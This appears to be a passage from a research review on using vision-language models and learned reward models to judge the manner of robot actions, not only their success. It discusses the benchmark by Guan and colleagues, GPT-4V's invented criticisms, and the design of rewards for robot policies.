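[(0.80 − 0.40) + (0.76 − 0.38)] / 2 = 0.39

The effect of the process is the average difference between the rows:

[(0.80 − 0.76) + (0.40 − 0.38)] / 2 = 0.03

The ending affects this score 13 times as much as the process does. A test that checked only which video scored higher would not show this. The good process scores higher in both columns, so the scorer would appear perfect at judging the process.

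The four videos must differ only in process and ending. In a simulator, researchers could record each process and each ending separately and then join them, using the same final frames for both videos with the same ending. The join might be visible, so all four videos should have one at the same point. The test would also need many scenes, to check that a score difference of 0.03 is larger than the changes caused by lighting or the camera.

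Scoring the same videos with only the instruction "close the drawer" would help in interpreting the result. The bang would no longer violate the instruction, so the effect of the process should shrink. If it doesn't, the scorer may be reacting to unusual movement. Human ratings of the videos would also help, because a ratio of 13 to 1 means little if the bad ending is a much worse fault than the bang. If people judged the two faults about equally bad, the same ratio would be strong evidence of ending bias.

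Existing recordings could supply some of the combinations. The benchmark by Liang and colleagues includes attempts where the robot moves correctly but doesn't achieve the result, but none of its four test sets is dedicated to attempts that achieve the result with poor execution. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) labels robot attempts separately for task progress, goal correctness, manipulation quality, safety and stability. The safety label is based on signs such as abnormal contact, and the stability label on signs such as jerky or reversed actions. Researchers could use labels like these to find attempts that reach the right goal unsafely and match them with safe ones.

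How much an effect of 0.03 matters in training depends on when the agent receives its reward. If reward comes at every step, a careful agent with 40 steps left after shutting the drawer collects 40 × 0.80 = 32. An agent that bangs the drawer shut collects more if it finishes three steps sooner (43 × 0.76 = 32.7). If reward comes only once, at the end, as in RoboCLIP, finishing sooner adds nothing, so the careful agent keeps its small advantage.

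## Judging manner when the task has succeeded

*Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) already provides half of such a crossed test. It uses videos of household tasks in which every attempt reaches the goal, but some do so carelessly or dangerously. The 175 videos cover 51 tasks and make up 114 test cases. Each case contains an instruction, two videos with the same fault, a list of the faults, a narration of a bad video, and a satisfactory video, which several cases may share. Most of the videos show a person using a grabber tool that looks like a robot's gripper, which was easier and safer than having a robot perform the tasks badly.

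The researchers gave GPT-4V, then OpenAI's image-reading model, up to 30 frames from each video in order and asked it to list any undesirable, harmful or risky behaviour. The prompt explained that there might be none. GPT-4V answered in words, whereas RoboCLIP and MineCLIP produce similarity scores. The benchmark therefore tests whether a general model can judge manner from video, but does not test RoboCLIP or MineCLIP.

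Some faults are visible only partway through the video, while others can still be seen at the end. In one video, the gripper drops a ceramic bowl into a box, where it bounces and lands upright. In another, the gripper knocks a pot towards the edge of the table, and the pot stays there. Of the five narrations printed in the paper, four describe faults that leave a visible trace, such as spilled juice. The benchmark's videos therefore hold task success constant, but not everything else about the final scene. Guan and colleagues also didn't test GPT-4V on single or shuffled frames, so their results measure how it judges manner but don't show how much it relies on motion.

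### Real faults and invented ones

GPT-4V found 69.4% of the listed faults. It made 262 criticisms of the bad videos, and 62.2% of those criticisms were valid. The researchers judged each one by hand, so a criticism could count as valid even if the fault wasn't on their list.

They also sorted the errors by type, and by far the most common was criticism of an event that didn't happen, with 116 instances. Only 99 criticisms failed to identify a real fault, so some of the invented events were probably details within valid criticisms, such as a made-up explanation for a real spill. Other criticisms got the cause wrong by linking two unrelated events. In two cases, GPT-4V objected to something harmless, such as releasing scissors above a table when the person receiving them already had a firm hold.

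A criticism can also be true but useless to the robot. When carrots fell out of a bag, GPT-4V's criticism was that the robot had lifted the bag without securing the contents. It didn't include the remedy, which was to hold the bag's opening closed. Of the criticisms that identified a real fault, 69% also gave a correct cause that the robot could act on.

The satisfactory videos exposed a more serious problem. The table shows how often each model reported at least one fault.

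| | Bad videos | Good videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4V after a person checked its claims | 78.1% | 1.8% |

GPT-4V criticised good videos as often as bad ones, so whether it criticised a video did not indicate whether the video was good. Gemini, which could take only 16 frames, found 18.2% of the faults, and 44.9% of its criticisms were valid. Guan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V is the better critic. That holds if someone sorts the true criticisms from the false ones, but Gemini was more informative as a yes-or-no signal because it criticised bad videos more often than good ones.

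### Not seeing a fault, or not knowing that it is one

A model may miss a fault because it doesn't detect the event or because it doesn't recognise that the event is bad. To separate these causes, Guan and colleagues gave the text model GPT-4 the written narrations instead of the videos and asked which steps were undesirable. It located and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases. GPT-4 could evidently recognise dropped bowls and spilled juice as faults, which suggests that models given video fail mostly because they don't detect what happened.

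The researchers acknowledge, though, that the test was generous. The person who wrote that "a yellow vegetable jumps out of the pan" had already picked out the event that matters. The narrations also cover only bad videos, so GPT-4 could not wrongly flag a good one.

When GPT-4V saw a good and a bad video of the same task together, it preferred the good one 95.6% of the time. The frames therefore contained enough information for it to tell the two apart, even though it criticised almost every video it saw alone. Part of the problem may have been that it had no standard for how much imperfection to tolerate, which a second video supplies. But its criticisms were no more accurate than before. Only 60.7% of those it gave in the comparisons were valid, so it often chose the right video while citing something that hadn't happened.

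GPT-4V also tended to prefer one video when the two were equally good. It rated a good video and its mirror image equal only 3.7% of the time, and it never rated two videos with the same fault equal. Random choices would add noise to an agent's training without biasing it, but choices that followed the lighting or the camera angle would train the agent to satisfy that preference instead. The problem would grow during training, because an improving agent produces more attempts of nearly equal quality.

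### A person as the perception system

If GPT-4V's main weakness is that it invents events, checking the events should help. Guan and colleagues had people check whether each event that GPT-4V criticised had occurred, then told GPT-4V which ones hadn't, presenting the feedback as coming from a perfect perception model. After this feedback, 98.0% of the criticisms were valid, and false alarms on good videos almost disappeared.

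The share of faults found fell from 69.4% to 62.8%, because GPT-4V tended to delete a criticism that contained a false detail rather than correct it. The check also can't recover a fault GPT-4V never mentioned, so more than a third of the faults remained undetected. The 98.0% is best read as the joint result of GPT-4V's knowledge and a person's eyesight. Guan and colleagues propose replacing the person with specialised tools, such as object detectors, depth cameras, microphones and force sensors.

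*RoboGaze* (2026) automates a similar step. Several copies of a video-language model look for different kinds of failure, and another copy verifies their findings. This raised accuracy on faultless clips from 17% to 85%. However, the clips are AI-generated videos of robots, and their faults typically violate physics or the task's logic. A checker that catches an object passing through a table might still miss a real robot setting down a bowl too hard.

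### Is style easier to judge than correctness?

Guan and colleagues argue that large models are better at judging style than at verifying that a plan is correct. Style here means preferences that a robot can violate and still complete the task. Their benchmark can't test this, because the robot reaches the goal in every video. The evidence they cite for weak verification comes from reasoning problems in text.

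The results support a narrower claim, that GPT-4 knows many preferences people wouldn't think to write into an instruction and can apply them to a written account. Applying them to video is a kind of verification, and GPT-4V failed at it, finding fault with 94% of the good videos.

Results from Tian and colleagues suggest that, in robot videos, execution may be harder for reward models to judge than outcome. They compared human scores for real robot attempts with scores from three reward models, ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL (using GPT-5). On pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. On tool-use tasks, where the quality of execution matters more, agreement was 52% to 62%, and guessing would give 50%. Outcome and execution both varied in these videos, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two skills. In a pouring task, scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising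 while nuts spilled outside the plate.

### Five tasks on a real robot

Guan and colleagues also used the criticisms to change a robot's behaviour. A language model writes a short program that controls a robot arm through functions for moving, rotating, pausing and gripping with a chosen force. The robot runs the program, GPT-4V criticises the behaviour in the video, and the language model revises the program.

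| Task | Fault at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over scissors | Points towards the person | Turned them round after one criticism |
| Lift an open bag | Gripped the bottom, spilling the contents | Held the opening after three attempts on average |
| Pick up bread | Squashed it | Reduced the force to a minimum after about five rounds |
| Put down a knife | Tip struck the cutting board | Placed it gently after two rounds |
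| Take a spoon out of a jar | Sauce dripped on the counter | Took another route, but still didn't wait for the drips |

In the spoon task, the program could have paused over the jar. The criticism mentioned the drips on the counter but not their cause, and the language model didn't infer it.

This shows that written criticism can improve manner without anyone listing rules beforehand. The improvement also depended on the program having suitable controls. The gripping force wasn't visible to GPT-4V, but the squashed bread was, and the language model could lower a force setting in response. Guan and colleagues did not run the same tasks with a language model that revised its program without criticism, so some of the improvement could have come from repeated attempts.

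The loop is supposed to stop when GPT-4V finds nothing wrong. If GPT-4V passes only 6% of good videos and each review is independent, it would reject a flawless program about 16 times on average before passing it. Guan and colleagues recognise that the loop has no clear stopping point and see this as a reason to check the criticisms.

### From a written criticism to a numerical reward

A language model can act on the advice to grip more softly, but a standard reinforcement learning agent needs a numerical reward. Guan and colleagues suggest treating the video with fewer faults as the better one and training the agent on the resulting preferences. They chose not to pursue this, because a preference indicates which of two attempts is worse but not what to change, so the agent needs many more attempts to learn from it.

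Counting faults also treats a drop of sauce and a blade near someone's hand as equally bad. And an arm that never moves commits no faults at all, so the reward has to include success. One formula that handles both problems is

r = G − λ Σ wₖpₖ

where G is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, pₖ is the estimated probability that fault k occurred, and wₖ is its severity. The constant λ has to keep the total penalty below 1, so that a rough success still earns more than doing nothing. With a penalty of 0.3, a rough success earns 0.7, a careful one earns 1 and an idle arm earns 0.

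Invalid criticisms affect such a reward only if their number varies from one video to another, since an equal penalty for every attempt doesn't change which scores best. GPT-4V made an average of 2.3 criticisms per bad video, of which 0.9 were invalid. Just one extra invalid criticism of an attempt can hide the fact that it corrected a real fault.

The agent would also learn faster if the penalty arrived when the fault occurred. Tian and colleagues tried to get GVL to penalise faults as they happen by adding examples of bad behaviour to its prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Adding videos of the failures improved its rankings by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved them by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

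Nobody had labelled those videos moment by moment, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of videos ten times and kept scores whose totals ranked the pair as a person had. *CLIFT* (2026) uses a similar selection to train a reusable reward model for progress, quality and safety. This method produces a reward for every step from a few human choices, but each choice constrains only the two videos' totals. If a robot slams a drawer at step 50, a sequence of scores that drops at step 20 can still rank the videos correctly while penalising the wrong action.

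### Newer judges of execution

Video-language judges from 2026 appear to perform very differently depending on whether they compare two videos or grade one. In *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), eight video-language models described each video's smoothness, progress and visible contact, then used the descriptions to choose the better of two attempts. Their choices matched the majority choice of three people in 78% to 87% of 200 pairs from the LIBERO simulator, and in 88.5% to 93% of pairs from a simulator calibrated to a real robot.

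However, these pairs mix successes and failures. If half of them contained one success and one failure, a judge that always chose the success and guessed on the rest would agree with people about 75% of the time, provided people also preferred the successes. Wang and colleagues show only one example with two successful attempts. One robot places an object smoothly, while the other needs a second try to grasp it, and the model preferred the smooth attempt.

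*Shades of Success* (2026) had one of the same models, Qwen3-VL-32B, grade single videos from 1 to 5 using the human raters' criteria. Over 105 attempts at seven tasks, its grades had a correlation of only 0.28 with the human ratings. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would put about 59% of pairs in the same order as the raters. In *R2S-Eval*, the same model agreed with people on 87% of LIBERO pairs. The tasks differ, but the gap resembles the one Guan and colleagues found, where GPT-4V chose well between two videos but was useless at judging whether a single video passed or failed.

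More specialised judges do better at grading single attempts. On the same 105 videos, a model that estimates progress reached 0.50, and a score built from explicit constraints on the objects reached 0.81. *Eval-Actions* (2026) trained an evaluator on experts' grades of real robot attempts, and the evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the experts' grades on the test set. Both studies include failed attempts, so part of each figure reflects whether the robot completed the task. Still, the results suggest that much of what people care about can be measured, and that general models haven't learned to grade it without help.

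Some information about manner may be missing from the video. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for safe robot manipulation, treats its human labels as a visual check rather than the physical truth, because brief contacts and small clearance violations can be hard to see in rendered videos. Tian and colleagues counter that poor visibility can't explain the errors they found, since people judged the same attempts without feeling any forces. Both points can hold, because a judge may miss some faults that a person would easily see and others that no camera could show.

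A still picture can replace the video for some preferences. *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026) draws several possible paths as coloured dotted lines on one image and asks a model which best fits a request, such as a zigzag route. Further training on a few examples raised small models' accuracy by 10 to 57 percentage points. Drawing the paths makes the shape of a movement easy to judge before the robot moves, though a line may not show the movement's speed or force.

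### Human-likeness without the robot's appearance

The strictest recent test of movement, in *Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of humanoid robots, performing actions such as walking, boxing and jumping. The researchers converted every clip into the movements of the same plain body model, so that raters couldn't identify a robot by its metal limbs. Thirty people rated how human each movement looked from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the action achieved anything, and the researchers kept the ratings of the 25 who were most consistent.

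Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the same plain figures had a correlation of at most 0.23 with the human ratings, even when it was prompted to examine fluency, coordination and stability in turn. Qwen3-VL-Plus gave nearly the same rating to every clip, and an agent cannot learn from a constant reward. Google and other developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Li and colleagues trained a small network on the ratings, with sequences of body poses rather than video as input, and it reached a correlation of 0.68. When they removed the part that relates poses over time, the correlation fell to 0.36. This suggests that people were responding to the movement and not just to individual postures, although the removal also made the network smaller. Li and colleagues propose using this network as a reward, but they didn't train a robot with it.

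In *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked three methods of generating videos of four-legged robots in the same order as human raters did, including for naturalness. This seems to contradict the poor result for the same model, but the rankings compare only three averages, and chance alone would put those in the same order one time in six. Averaging over many clips also cancels out errors in individual scores that would matter to an agent rewarded for a single attempt.

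Even posture can be difficult for a model to judge. In *DAPPER* (2025), GPT-5 compared the height and tilt of a robot's body in pairs of three-second videos, using three frames from each. Its preferences were often inaccurate or undecided, even though a single frame shows both height and tilt.

### Policies trained with a video judge

*PhySA* (2026) puts a video-language model's judgement directly into the reward for a walking humanoid. The model scores a rendered clip for qualities that depend on the whole movement, such as the symmetry of the stride. The method smooths the scores by combining 80% of the previous average with 20% of the new score, then sets

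r = (smoothed score)/10 − 0.5

A smoothed score of 8 therefore adds 0.3 to the reward at each step, and a score of 4 subtracts 0.1.

The walk did become smoother, but *PhySA* attributes this to a separate correction reward, not the video score. How the agent receives the score may explain why. In this simulator, an episode ends when the robot falls, so adding a constant 0.3 per step rewards the robot for staying up longer, whatever its gait. A constant −0.1 would give it a slight incentive to fall sooner. Four models largely agreed on the scores, with an average correlation of 0.76, but *PhySA* does not establish what the scores measure.

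In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) expressed the judgement of movement in words, as Guan and colleagues did, and then had people judge the results. A language model writes a reward as a program that can use measurements such as joint positions and foot contacts, and a new policy trains on it without receiving a video score. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of the policy and describes how its movement departs from the request. The language model then uses that description and a record of earlier attempts to revise the reward.

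The requests specify manner explicitly. A robot dog has to trot, for example, with diagonally opposite legs moving together. A panel of three other video-language models rated the resulting movements from 1 to 5, and Sadikoglu and colleagues also measured the gait from the simulator's data. Here are the results for trotting with four of the methods they compared:

| Method | Panel's rating | Measured gait accuracy |
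|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The panel barely distinguished a gait with 87% accuracy from one with 10%. But the accuracy measure multiplies scores for staying up, keeping to the requested speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly, so even a dog that trotted well would score badly at the wrong speed. Still, an agent rewarded by this panel would have gained little reward by improving on Language2Reward's gait.

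Video criticism seemed to help the search for a good reward. For a canter, a three-beat running gait, the full method reached 70.5% accuracy. Removing the record of earlier attempts lowered accuracy to 19.6%, and removing the video criticism as well lowered it to 1.4%. The other two gaits tested this way followed the same pattern, but the criticism added only 2 and 6 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single search, so a repeat could give different results.

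People compared videos of ROOT's policies with those of five other methods for the canter, a sideways crab-like crawl and a spider-like creep. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. That lead is modest, considering that some of the other methods' policies had gait accuracies below 2%. On the crawl and the creep, people preferred ROOT's even though another method had a higher measured accuracy, so foot contacts alone don't capture what people look for in a movement.
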